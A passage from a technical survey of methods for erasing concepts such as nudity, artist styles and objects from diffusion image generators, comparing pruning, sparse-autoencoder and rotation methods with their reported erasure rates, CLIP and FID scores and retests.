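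The prompts may have contributed to the problem. The "male" list contains the word "person" alongside "man", "boy" and "father", while the "female" list has no such neutral word. Silencing the weights that respond to the "male" list could therefore remove some that the model needs to generate people in general. But this wouldn't explain why people disappear when the "female" neurons are silenced. The gender edit is also heavier than the others, with a larger $k$ and masks from more rounds.

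Chavhan and colleagues do not recommend the method for correcting gender bias. A given mask shifts every profession toward the same gender, so a model that drew only male carpenters would draw mostly female ones instead. A user who wanted a mixture would have to alternate between masks.

### A retest on two versions of Stable Diffusion

Li and colleagues retested ConceptPrune in the paper that introduces their own method, CeFlune. They erased six concepts, one at a time, and generated pictures from 200 prompts for each. The table gives the erasure rates before and after the edit for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3. The last row gives the CLIP scores on 200 everyday captions.

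| Concept | SD 1.4 before | SD 1.4 after | SD 3 before | SD 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 25.0% | 85.5% | 52.5% | 100.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.0% | 74.5% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
| Church | 1.5% | 76.0% | 33.5% | 100.0% |
| Garbage truck | 3.0% | 99.5% | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| Parachute | 23.5% | 93.5% | 12.5% | 100.0% |
| Tench | 32.0% | 100.0% | 47.5% | 100.0% |
| Mean | 14.17% | 88.17% | 31.42% | 97.75% |
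| Mean CLIP score | 25.75 | 25.56 | 25.37 | 15.16 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the mean erasure rate rose to 88.17% and the CLIP score hardly changed. Seven entries in the comparison, including CeFlune, erased more, but all had lower CLIP scores. Erasure was weakest for Van Gogh's style and the church, which the detectors still found in about a quarter of the pictures. In the test by Chavhan and colleagues, the classifier recognised an erased church in only 6% of images. Li and colleagues used only prompts that had passed their screening with the unedited model, so their test may be harder.

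ConceptPrune looks much worse when the test includes concepts closely related to the erased one. Erasing Van Gogh's style raised the erasure rate for five other painters from 6.2% to 39.2%, even though the test counts a style as present if it appears anywhere in the classifier's top ten predictions.

The same rule makes the target harder to erase, because a faint trace of Van Gogh is enough for detection. But other methods faced the same difficulty, and three of the six compared with ConceptPrune here removed Van Gogh more often and the other painters less often. ESD made Van Gogh undetectable in 90.0% of pictures and the other painters in 37.0%. AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the model, did so in 92.0% and 27.2%, and CeFlune in 100.0% and 22.8%. UCE did far less harm to the other painters, at 12.8%, but it removed Van Gogh from only 43.5% of pictures.

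Almost all unrelated objects remained recognisable after the edit, but the CLIP score, which measures how closely images match their prompts, fell from 30.38 to 29.07. The edit can evidently harm other parts of a requested scene even when the object remains recognisable.

On Stable Diffusion 3, the erasure rate of 97.75% is close to meaningless because the edited model can draw almost nothing on request, including parachutes. Its CLIP score fell to 15.16, near the 14.07 of the badly damaged SAeUron model on version 1.4, and was below 16 for each of the six concepts. Li and colleagues had also screened their prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the unedited Stable Diffusion 3 already left out the concept, or drew it unrecognisably, in 31.42% of pictures, so part of the erasure rate was there before the edit.

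Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. A $k$ and number of rounds chosen for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may suit it badly. Chavhan and colleagues had applied their method to Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL, where it reduced the match with painters' prompts more than UCE in nine of ten comparisons. But both models have a U-Net, and the results include no score for general picture quality. The retest therefore shows that one adaptation failed. Li and colleagues also adapted SalUn, which retrains weights selected by their gradients, and it reached 92.75% on Stable Diffusion 3 with a CLIP score of 25.82, so adaptation alone doesn't have to break the model.

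### The plain union of several masks

A company may want to remove dozens of concepts, such as every painter who has objected to imitation. The simplest way is to take the union of the concepts' masks and silence every weight in it, as Cones does to add several subjects. This is almost certain to remove each target, because every weight in its mask is silenced, but the damage to everything else grows as more concepts are added.

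Chavhan and colleagues report that the classifier recognised the erased objects in 7% of pictures after a joint edit, compared with 4% for UCE. They conclude that ConceptPrune preserves other content better than UCE, but their figures are mixed. ConceptPrune has a slightly better FID (17.5 against 17.7) but a lower CLIP score (29.9 against 31.0). They also warn that erasing a very large number of objects may degrade picture quality.

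Deng and colleagues tested joint removal more thoroughly, first erasing all ten Imagenette classes, then erasing five and keeping the other five. The CLIP scores are for COCO captions.

| Measure | Unedited | ConceptPrune | UCE | Forget-It-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten erased: objects recognised | 90.3% | 7.3% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| All ten erased: CLIP score | 31.42 | 27.93 | 29.25 | 29.56 |
| Five erased: erased objects recognised | 86.3% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
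| Five erased: kept objects recognised | 94.3% | 52.4% | 71.9% | 76.7% |

With five masks joined, ConceptPrune lost nearly half of the objects it was supposed to keep, whereas a single mask had left 85.9% recognisable. The damage varied widely by class, with the classifier still recognising 84.0% of French horns but only 22.5% of gas pumps. Gas pumps may have depended on some of the same weights as the three machines among the five erased classes (the garbage truck, the cassette player and the chain saw).

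### How Forget-It-All treats shared weights

Forget-It-All, which Deng and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, also silences individual weights in the second feed-forward matrix. It differs from ConceptPrune in how it scores weights and how it handles those that several concepts share.

For a weight $W_{ij}$, let $X_j$ be the activations of hidden unit $j$ at all positions and $Y_i$ the values of output $i$ at the same positions. The score multiplies the Wanda score by the absolute cosine of the angle between the two lists. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this simplifies to

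$$U_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{|\langle X_j,Y_i\rangle|}{\lVert Y_i\rVert}.$$

A very active hidden unit can still score low if its activity has no consistent relation to the output. But because the score uses an absolute value, a contribution that works against the output counts as much as one that supports it.

Deng and colleagues then compare prompts with and without the concept, such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table":

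$$S_{ij}=\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b),$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean scores for the two kinds of prompt and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation for the plain prompts. This deals with two weaknesses in ConceptPrune's rule, which accepts any difference, however small, and ranks weights by their score for the target alone. In the earlier three-weight example, ConceptPrune silenced weight C, whose score rose only from 5.9 to 6.0, and left weight A, whose score rose from 0.4 to 1.0. With a standard deviation of 0.2 for both, A would score 0.4 in Forget-It-All and C would score zero.

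The method next combines each weight's scores $S_{ij}$ from the denoising rounds into a total. Half of the total is the average $S_{ij}$, and the other half is the share of rounds in which $S_{ij}$ is among the highest in the layer. A weight that responds in only one round therefore ranks lower than one that responds steadily. A concept's mask includes only weights that rank near the top of both their row and the whole layer.

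To join the masks, Deng and colleagues count how many of the $C$ target concepts selected each weight:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}M^{(c)}_{ij},\qquad\text{silence the weight if }\ 0<s_{ij}<\lceil\alpha C\rceil.$$

Deng and colleagues assume that a weight selected for most of the targets is used for image generation in general, so they leave it unchanged. For objects they set $\alpha=0.6$, which means that with ten targets they leave a weight unchanged if it was selected for at least six. In the ten-object test, 207,571 weights were selected for at least one object. The next table shows the results as they left more of the shared weights unchanged.

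| A weight survives if selected for | Weights spared | Erased objects recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such rule (plain union) | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| At least 8 of 10 objects | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| At least 6 of 10 objects | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| At least 4 of 10 objects | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

Sparing 127 weights, fewer than one in a thousand of those selected, recovered 0.80 of the 3.10 points lost by silencing the plain union. If the result holds up, a few weights matter a great deal for image generation in general. They may belong to hidden units with extremely high activity, which would rank highly for any prompt. Silencing only these 127 weights would be an easy check, but Deng and colleagues do not report that test.

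The table also shows the separate effects of Forget-It-All's two changes to ConceptPrune. With a plain union, Forget-It-All's selection reduces recognition of the erased objects from 7.3% to 1.6%, but the CLIP score improves only from 27.93 to 28.32. Better selection therefore explains the stronger erasure, while most of the gain in quality comes from sparing shared weights.

Deng and colleagues' stronger erasure may come partly from tuning. They used 3% of weights instead of 0.7% for the parachute, the golf ball and the gas pump, and they recommend the larger share for concepts that are hard to remove. ConceptPrune uses the same $k$ for every object and did worst on the golf ball, with 33.2% still recognisable.

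The sharing rule counts only the concepts on the removal list, so it can remove weights that other concepts need. Suppose a weight helps to draw wheels. If the garbage truck is the only target with wheels, the count is one and the rule removes the weight, even though cars and bicycles need it too. When the targets resemble one another, the rule can instead spare weights that should be removed. A weight selected for five painters may serve painting in general, which is worth protecting, but the painters' styles may also depend on it. Deng and colleagues had to raise $\alpha$ to 0.8 to remove styles effectively. Read literally, the rule also removes nothing when there is only one target, since $\lceil0.6\times1\rceil=1$ would spare every weight in the mask.

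Forget-It-All also did better than ConceptPrune on the other joint tests. With five painters removed together, its FID was 16.7, compared with 18.4 for ConceptPrune. Its edited pictures matched the painter's prompt less well than the originals in 83.4% of cases, compared with 79.6% for ConceptPrune. On the nudity prompts, it reduced the number of exposed body parts from 743 to 32. The search takes about 11 seconds per concept. Picture quality still declines as more concepts are removed, and Deng and colleagues consider it acceptable up to about 45 ImageNet objects.

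### Learning the mask from an erasure loss

An earlier method trains the mask for the purpose of erasing, much as Cones trains one to add a subject. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu combine pruning with the training objective of ESD. The unedited model first provides a target for the noise estimate:

$$\epsilon^*=\epsilon_\varnothing-(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing).$$

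This is the guidance formula with a strength of −1. Ordinary guidance pushes the picture towards the prompt $c$, and this target pushes it away. The weights $\theta$ keep their values, and training adjusts only a mask to bring the model's estimate close to the target:

$$\min_m\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_{\theta\odot M(m)}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon^*\rVert_2^2\right],\qquad M(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10m}}.$$

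Every entry of $m$ starts at 1, which makes the mask value almost exactly 1 and leaves the weight fully active. After 250 training steps, the method silences each weight whose mask value has dropped to 0.5 or below. These weights have already lost at least half their strength during training, whereas the published settings for Cones suggest a loss of a few per cent before a weight is set to zero. Rounding should therefore change the model less than it does in Cones.

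The mask for nudity silences 0.0012% of the weights, about a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune silences. Silencing them raised the erasure rate on test prompts for nudity from ESD's 80% to 95%. The number of exposed body parts on I2P fell from 817 to 19, compared with 122 for ESD. For Van Gogh's style, the erasure rate rose from 84% to 100%. The gains for objects were tiny. The rate for the church rose from 86% to 88%, a difference of one picture out of 50.

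Yang and colleagues also tried silencing whole units, choosing the one in each layer whose activity ESD had changed most. The erasure rate for nudity was 87%, and the FID rose to 17.31, compared with 13.60 for the mask of single weights and 14.32 for ESD. They suggest that the units are also used for other concepts. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between weights and units, because the weights were selected through training and the units by a ranking of activity.

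The trained masks also give evidence about where to prune. For styles, Yang and colleagues searched only cross-attention, and most of the weights they silenced were in the value matrices. Pruning those matrices had worked poorly for Chavhan and colleagues, and when Deng and colleagues tried it on the ten objects, the classifier still recognised them 73.4% of the time. The success with Van Gogh suggests that pruning value matrices can work well for erasing a style if the selection rule suits them.

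The loss contains no term for other concepts, so training does not penalise damage to Monet's style. Yang and colleagues checked other content mainly with the FID, which was 15.08 after they erased Van Gogh's style. Such a general measure can easily miss damage to a few painters' styles.

### A checklist for judging an erasure

Erasure and remaining usefulness need to be judged together, as *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) argues. Deng and colleagues do this with the harmonic mean of the share of erased objects that the classifier no longer recognises and the share of kept objects that it still does. A model that could draw nothing would score zero. In the test with five erased objects, ConceptPrune scores 68.1 out of 100 and Forget-It-All scores 86.0. The score depends on which kept concepts are included. Unusual inputs can also bring erased concepts back, so a good result on ordinary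 prompts does not guarantee that the removal is permanent.

1. Measure the target on prompts for which the unedited model reliably draws it, and give the unedited model's erasure rate next to the new one.
2. Test close relatives separately. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) finds most erasure methods vulnerable on concepts that look similar to the target or are related in meaning. After erasing "cup", *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* checks "wine glass".
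3. Test unrelated prompts with a detector as well as a CLIP score. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) uses a list of 13 concepts and, after erasing one, generates ten pictures of each of the other 12.
4. Paraphrase the target, use its other names, combine it with other things and change the style or setting. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a shift towards such tests from early evaluations that relied on a few direct prompts.
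5. Compare picture quality and the match with everyday captions before and after the edit, and disregard a high erasure rate if either has collapsed.

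## Neurons that carry several concepts

Erasing one concept often harms others. When ConceptPrune removes Van Gogh's style, for example, it also damages other painters' styles. This may only be because the styles share features, since removing a weight that does nothing but help draw thick paint would affect every style that uses thick paint. Neurons may also be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. This would be more troublesome, because silencing such a neuron to erase cats would also harm cars, however carefully researchers chose their reference prompts.

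A layer can represent more concepts than it has units if it encodes each concept as a pattern across many units. Neurons in such a layer are likely to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several concepts. For example, in a layer with two units, a cat might produce the values (0.8, 0.6) and a car (0.6, −0.8). Both units are active for both concepts, so silencing the first unit damages the cat and the car.

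An edit can avoid this by removing a direction instead of a unit. If $d$ is the cat's direction, with length one, the edit

$$x'=x-\langle x,d\rangle\,d$$

removes the cat completely. It leaves the car unchanged, because the two directions are at right angles ($0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0$). But two units have room for only two directions at right angles. If a dog has the values (1, 0), removing the cat's direction turns them into (0.36, −0.48), which is shorter and points elsewhere. Working with directions therefore solves the problem for the car but not for the dog.

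### Indirect evidence for neurons with several meanings

Xiahou and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons make it impossible to erase concepts precisely by selecting neurons. They don't record what any individual neuron responds to in their study. They cite earlier research on other networks as evidence that polysemantic neurons exist, and their own evidence is about the damage that erasure causes.

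They erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, one at a time. They used a detector to measure the erasure rate. To measure damage, they used prompts without the erased concept and calculated the FID between the edited model's pictures and the original model's. The table gives averages over the four concepts. ConceptACP is their own method.

| Method | SD 1.4 erasure rate | SD 1.4 FID | SDXL erasure rate | SDXL FID |
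|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73.3% | 87.0 | 41.6% | 81.0 |
| UCE | 66.2% | 65.1 | 45.0% | 96.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 51.3% | 81.1 | 77.9% | 197.3 |
| SAeUron | 97.4% | 266.8 | 42.1% | 47.4 |
| ConceptACP | 95.4% | 82.3 | 89.2% | 43.4 |

ConceptACP uses a sparse autoencoder to calculate what one cross-attention block would output without the concept. It then trains the block's weights to produce that output and discards the autoencoder. On Stable Diffusion XL, it erased more than ConceptPrune and did far less damage, but on version 1.4 it did about as much damage as ConceptPrune. Unlike ConceptPrune, ConceptACP also has a training term that penalises changes on prompts without the target. This term could explain the better result on XL even if no neuron were polysemantic.

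Xiahou and colleagues also looked inside the edited models. They listed the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after each edit. Let $r_c$ be the share of features that stay on the list for prompts with the target, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share for prompts without it. Their overlap score is

$$\mathrm{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}.$$

On SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of XL, ConceptPrune scored 0.58 and ConceptACP 0.90. A score near 0.5 is ambiguous, because an edit scores 0.5 if it changes nothing or if it replaces every feature on both lists. Few of the features survived ConceptPrune's edit on unrelated prompts, which suggests that the edit disturbed the model broadly. The researchers acknowledge that the score may favour methods based on autoencoders, and ConceptACP trains the model to change the same kind of feature that the score measures.

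There is also some evidence against widespread polysemantic weights. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ConceptPrune, five unrelated objects remained almost as recognisable as before. If most of the silenced weights had also served unrelated concepts, those objects should have become harder to recognise, unless other weights could take over. Recording the same weights or units across hundreds of unrelated prompts would test this more directly.

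### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions from a layer's mixed activity. Let $x$ be the list of activations at one image position, which has 1,280 numbers in SAeUron. The encoder converts it into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder reconstructs the original list from them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

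ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest numbers. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned constants. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix, $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Training minimises

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\alpha L_{\text{aux}}.$$

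The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second makes features that have long been inactive contribute to the reconstruction, so that they don't stay unused.

Neither term in the autoencoder's training loss refers to concepts. Training favors separate features for cats and cars because the autoencoder can then reconstruct a picture of either with fewer active features, but it doesn't guarantee a separate feature for everything a prompt can name. Xiahou and colleagues found one feature in SDXL-Turbo whose suppression removed nudity. For the church, suppressing any one of the five most active features did not fully remove the building.

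Silencing feature $i$ subtracts its contribution from the layer's activity:

$$x'=x-z_i w_i.$$

Removing a feature can change all 1,280 activations a little, in the proportions given by $w_i$, but only at positions where the feature is active. Silencing a unit sets one activation to zero at every position, no matter which concepts contributed to it. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with a feature for each concept could remove the cat without changing the car.

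### SAeUron inside the U-Net

Cywiński and Deja train two autoencoders, one for objects and one for styles, on the output of cross-attention blocks in the U-Net. To get training data, they run 81,600 simple prompts and record the blocks' output at all 50 denoising steps. Each recording is a 16 by 16 grid, and each position in the grid is a separate training example.

To find the features for a concept $c$, they compare average activations on images with the concept, $\mu_i^{c}$, and without it, $\mu_i^{\neg c}$:

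$$\mathrm{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i^{c}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{c}}-\frac{\mu_i^{\neg c}}{\sum_j\mu_j^{\neg c}}.$$

The calculation is separate for each time step. Dividing by the sums turns each average into a share of total activity, which reduces the influence of features that are active for almost everything. On average, 1.9 features per object pass the threshold.

Whenever one of these features is more active than its average over all the validation images, SAeUron replaces its activation $z_i$ with

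$$z_i'=\gamma\,\mu_i^{c}\,z_i,\qquad \gamma<0.$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and averages 3 on images with the concept. With $\gamma=-1$, the edit changes the activation to −9. This subtracts $12w_i$ from the layer's activity, four times as much as silencing the feature would. Negative activations never occur in training, because ReLU and TopK allow only zero and positive values.

A simple classifier could usually identify the object in a picture from the selected features alone. But a classifier given the same number of randomly chosen features also did far better than guessing, so information about an object is not confined to the features selected for it.

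Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. After they removed a style, a classifier failed to recognise it in 96.8% of pictures, but still recognised other styles in 98.7% and the objects in 98.1%. Removing objects was harder. The classifier failed to recognise the removed object in 84.2% of pictures, and still recognised other objects in 90.1% but the requested style in only 76.8%.

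### Why the retests of SAeUron look so different

In the retest by Li and colleagues, SAeUron removed every target but also nearly everything else, and the mean CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 25.75 to 14.07. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, the detector found none of five unrelated objects in any picture. The erasure rate for five other painters was only 54.6%, probably because the top-ten rule for detecting styles is lenient. The CLIP score for those painters fell to 14.02, so the pictures hardly matched their prompts.

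The result from Xiahou and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is similar, with an erasure rate of 97.4% and an FID about three times that of the next-worst method. Both teams were promoting methods of their own, but two separate retests are unlikely to have found the same collapse by accident. The original test differs from the one by Li and colleagues in several ways:

| | Original test | Retest |
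|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned on the benchmark's objects and styles | Ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Target prompts | One fixed pattern, "An image of … in … style" | 200 varied prompts per concept |
| Test of other content | Classifiers for the benchmark's own objects and styles | Everyday captions, five painters and five objects |
| Settings | Tuned for each object, the same for all styles | Released weights where available, otherwise released code and settings |

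An autoencoder trained for the first generator was trained on a narrow range of activity. If the retest used one of the released autoencoders, that autoencoder may have reconstructed the activity of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 badly. An edit strength that suits the first generator may not suit Stable Diffusion 1.4 either. Because the formula multiplies $z_i$ by $\mu_i^{c}$, doubling all the activations quadruples the replacement value.

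A detail of the implementation could matter even more. The autoencoder's reconstruction always misses part of the original activity, $e=x-\hat x$. Cywiński and Deja write that they preserve this error. If so, the edited activity is

$$x'=x+\sum_{i\in F_c}(z_i'-z_i)\,w_i,$$

where $F_c$ is the set of selected features. A picture in which none of these features exceeds its threshold should then come out unchanged. In another account of SAeUron, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, write that the reconstruction replaces the original activity, and their formula has no error term. In that version, a poor autoencoder damages every picture, even one of a bicycle when the target is Van Gogh. Running the retest with the autoencoder in place but all features left alone would show how much of the collapse comes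 from reconstruction.

The negative multiplier also causes problems in the original setting. Cassano and colleagues found that, in the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a typical strength, 27.6% of the edited activation values lay outside the model's normal range. The activation vectors usually have a length of around 100, but some edited ones reached 1,000. A vision-language model detected visible artefacts, such as grey patches, in 57% of the edited pictures and 2% of the unedited ones. When the target was birds, the rate was 98%. The benchmark's classifiers can miss these artefacts because they only identify objects and styles.

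The automatic count may be too low. In a check on 150 pictures, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7% of those made with SAEmnesia, a related method that trains its autoencoder with concept labels. The vision-language model found them in 39.5%.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to detect the target. Where a selected feature was active, they replaced the activity at that position and its neighbours with activity from randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the same picture. This reduced the artefact rate for SAeUron from 57% to 16.3%, while the classifier failed to recognise the target almost as often as before (85.4% of pictures, down from 87.2%). Recognition of the requested style rose from 74.1% to 86.6%, but recognition of other objects fell from 85.6% to 81.1%. The features evidently detect the target well, and much of the visible damage comes from pushing them below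 zero. However, replacement hardly helped with dogs, and 52.9% of those pictures still had artefacts.

These artefacts explain only part of the disagreement. The original setting still produced recognisable styles in about three quarters of pictures, whereas the retest lost even unrelated objects. In experiments by Xiahou and colleagues, SAeUron also did much less damage on Stable Diffusion XL, with an FID of 47.4, though it erased only 42.1% of targets. The collapse on version 1.4 therefore most likely came from a mismatch between the generator, the autoencoder and the settings, which added to an existing weakness.

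### One feature of the text

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that controlling one neuron is enough to suppress nudity. The "neuron" is a feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the ninth block of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. The autoencoder learns 3,072 features from 30,000 texts, and 32 features can be active at once. Each feature is a direction across all 768 numbers in a text vector. The method leaves the U-Net unchanged.

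To find the feature, a language model writes 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". The score of a feature is the number of token positions where it is active, $f_i$, times its average activation:

$$s_i=f_i\cdot\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and $z_{ij}$ is the activation at position $j$, after scaling. A feature qualifies only if its score is above zero for prompts with the concept and exactly zero for those without it. This is much stricter than ConceptPrune's comparison.

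The method, Single Neuron-based Concept Erasure (SNCE), then subtracts the feature's direction from the text vectors $h$:

$$h'=h-\lambda\,z_i^{c}\,w_i,\qquad \lambda=0.8\text{ for nudity}.$$

The amount $z_i^{c}$ comes from a list of words for the concept, such as "nude" and "topless". Under this formula, the edit applies to every prompt, even one for a bowl of fruit.

He and colleagues generated pictures from I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts. They also generated pictures from COCO captions and calculated the FID against the unedited model's pictures.

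| Features suppressed | Body parts detected | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 30.97 | 15.85 |
| 10 | 23 | 30.89 | 16.53 |
| 20 | 17 | 30.87 | 16.64 |

One feature accounts for nearly all of the reduction. Of the 25 remaining detections, 18 were feet, bellies and armpits. However, some of the autoencoder's training texts also came from the I2P collection, so the test wasn't entirely new to it. Violence was harder to remove. The share of violent pictures fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, while ESD reduced it to 16.7% without an autoencoder.

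The result is good evidence that the text encoder represents explicit words for nudity compactly. It provides little evidence of where the U-Net stores the ability to draw a naked body, because removing "naked" from the text vectors is more like deleting a word from the prompt than removing knowledge from the image generator.

### Protecting features entangled with the target

Even good features can overlap, like the cat and the dog in the two-unit example. Shi, Wu and colleagues (*OrthoEraser*, 2026) look for features that a planned edit would disturb and restrict the edit to directions that do not affect them. They also work in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in its tenth layer, where attention from sensitive words to the nouns they describe stands out most.

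1. Find the sensitive features by comparing prompts with and without the concept.
2. Subtract their contributions from the text vectors and run the encoder of the autoencoder again.
3. Measure how much every other feature's activation has changed, $\delta_j=\mathbb{E}[\,|z_j-z_j'|\,]$, and call those with the largest changes coupled features.
4. Remove from the planned edit everything that lies along the coupled features' directions.

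If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span those of the coupled features, the last step and the edit are

$$d_{\text{raw}}=\sum_{i\in S}z_i w_i,\qquad d^*=(I-QQ^{\top})\,d_{\text{raw}},\qquad h'=h-\lambda d^*,$$

where $S$ is the set of sensitive features.

In the two-unit example, the target is the cat at (0.8, 0.6) and the protected direction is the dog at (1, 0). The projection sets the first number of the planned edit to zero, which gives $d^*=(0,0.6)$. Subtracting $d^*$ once turns the cat into (0.8, 0), which still has 64% of the original activity in the cat's direction. The edit must be about 2.8 times as strong to reduce that activity to zero. This may be why Shi and colleagues need a strength of 3, where SNCE uses 0.8. If a protected feature is part of what makes a picture nude, the projection protects that part too.

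OrthoEraser reduced the number of detected body parts from 646 to 5. The CLIP score on COCO captions barely changed, from 31.34 to 31.33, and the FID was only 1.15. Two controls support the choice of features. Suppressing the same number of random features left 598 detections, and amplifying the selected ones raised the count to 691.

The evidence for the projection is weaker. Shi and colleagues compare OrthoEraser with "direct suppression", which gave 17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64. SNCE with 20 features has exactly the same figures. If they come from SNCE, the two methods also differ in which layer they edit and how they set the edit's strength. OrthoEraser multiplies each direction by the feature's activation $z_i$ for the current prompt. When a caption contains nothing sensitive, $z_i$ should be close to zero and the edit should do almost nothing, with or without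 the projection. This alone could produce OrthoEraser's very low FID. Running OrthoEraser with $Q$ set to zero would show what the projection adds.

### Rotating weights instead of silencing them

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* goes further and drops the search for individual neurons or features. Its "neurons" are the columns of a key or value matrix $W$, each containing all the weights attached to one number of the text vector. Three edits, using prompts for a cat, test its claim that the direction of a column matters more than its length:

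| Edit | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,W$ | All columns become half as long | Hardly any change to the cat |
| $QW$, with one rotation $Q$ for the whole layer | All directions turn together | The content of the picture changes |
| $Q_i w_i$, with a separate rotation for each column | Directions turn independently | The picture falls apart |

The mathematics helps to explain the difference between the two rotations. A shared rotation preserves the distance between any two text vectors $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ after the matrix has transformed them:

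$$\lVert QW\tau_1-QW\tau_2\rVert=\lVert W\tau_1-W\tau_2\rVert.$$

Different words therefore remain as distinct as before. But the rest of the network does not rotate with them, so the vector for "cat" now has the effect that another vector used to have. With separate rotations, the columns no longer add up in the same way, and the distances between words also change.

The halving experiment is less informative. It shortens every column by the same factor, which preserves their relative lengths, while silencing a few neurons changes them. Halving the values also halves what the text contributes to the picture, but guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect and may compensate. To show that length carries little meaning, the experiment would have to shorten some columns and not others. The evidence also consists of example pictures for a single concept, and the paper calls the test a "toy experiment".

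The erasure method built on this idea looks for a rotation $P$ that moves the target's text vectors to those of a substitute and leaves other concepts in place:

$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\lVert PWC_1-WC_*\rVert_F^2+\lVert PWC_0-WC_0\rVert_F^2.$$

$C_1$ contains the text vectors of the target, $C_*$ those of the substitute and $C_0$ those of the concepts to keep. A standard matrix calculation gives the best rotation without any training. Exact matches for many targets can conflict, so for several targets the method replaces the first term with one that works on the whole space spanned by their vectors.

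In a test on five object classes, rotating the matrices reduced the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the erased class from 98.1% to 4.6%, and CLIP still recognised other classes in 98.7% of pictures. With UCE, which adds a correction to the matrices instead, the figures were 14.0% for erased classes and 98.5% for others. Adding a correction therefore did almost no harm to other classes in this test, although according to the argument for rotation it should have harmed them.

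The difference was larger when the researchers erased 100 celebrities together. A face detector still recognised 3.4% of the erased celebrities after the rotation and 58.7% after UCE. For celebrities who should have remained, the figures were 94.4% and 76.8%. But SPEED, which also adds a correction but restricts it to directions that interfere little with other concepts, came close to the rotation, with 5.2% of erased celebrities and 92.7% of the others recognised. Limiting interference with other concepts may therefore matter more than preserving the lengths and angles of the weight vectors. The rotation can also change every weight in the matrix, so it can erase a concept without identifying a small set of neurons responsible for it.

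## Locating concepts in larger components and newer models

Researchers also look for concepts in larger parts of an image generator, such as a layer, an attention head or a transformer block. A generator has tens or hundreds of these parts rather than millions, so it is practical to change a few at a time and see how the pictures change.

### Restoring layers and swapping their prompts

An early method, causal tracing, came from research on language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to Stable Diffusion in three steps:

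1. Generate a picture as usual, for example of a house in Van Gogh's style.
2. Add random noise to the word vectors for "Van Gogh" and run the model again, which removes the style.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy the output of one layer from the first run in every round.

If the picture matches the original caption again, as measured by the CLIP score, the layer counts as causal. Many of the U-Net's 70 layers passed this test, but which ones passed depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object. Most cross-attention layers made little difference. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer was causal, at the last token of the subject's name.

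However, a layer's copied output can carry information from outside the layer. The U-Net's first self-attention layer comes before its first cross-attention layer, so no text has reached it in the first round. In later rounds, its input is a picture that already shows Van Gogh's style. Copying its output may therefore bring back the style even if the layer stores nothing about Van Gogh.

The results also did not hold for newer models. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of two other generators, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. They therefore developed LocoGen, which removes information instead of restoring it. For example, it gives most cross-attention layers the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" but gives a few neighbouring layers "a house in the style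 of a painting". It tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and picks the group where this change most reduces the picture's CLIP match with the original prompt.

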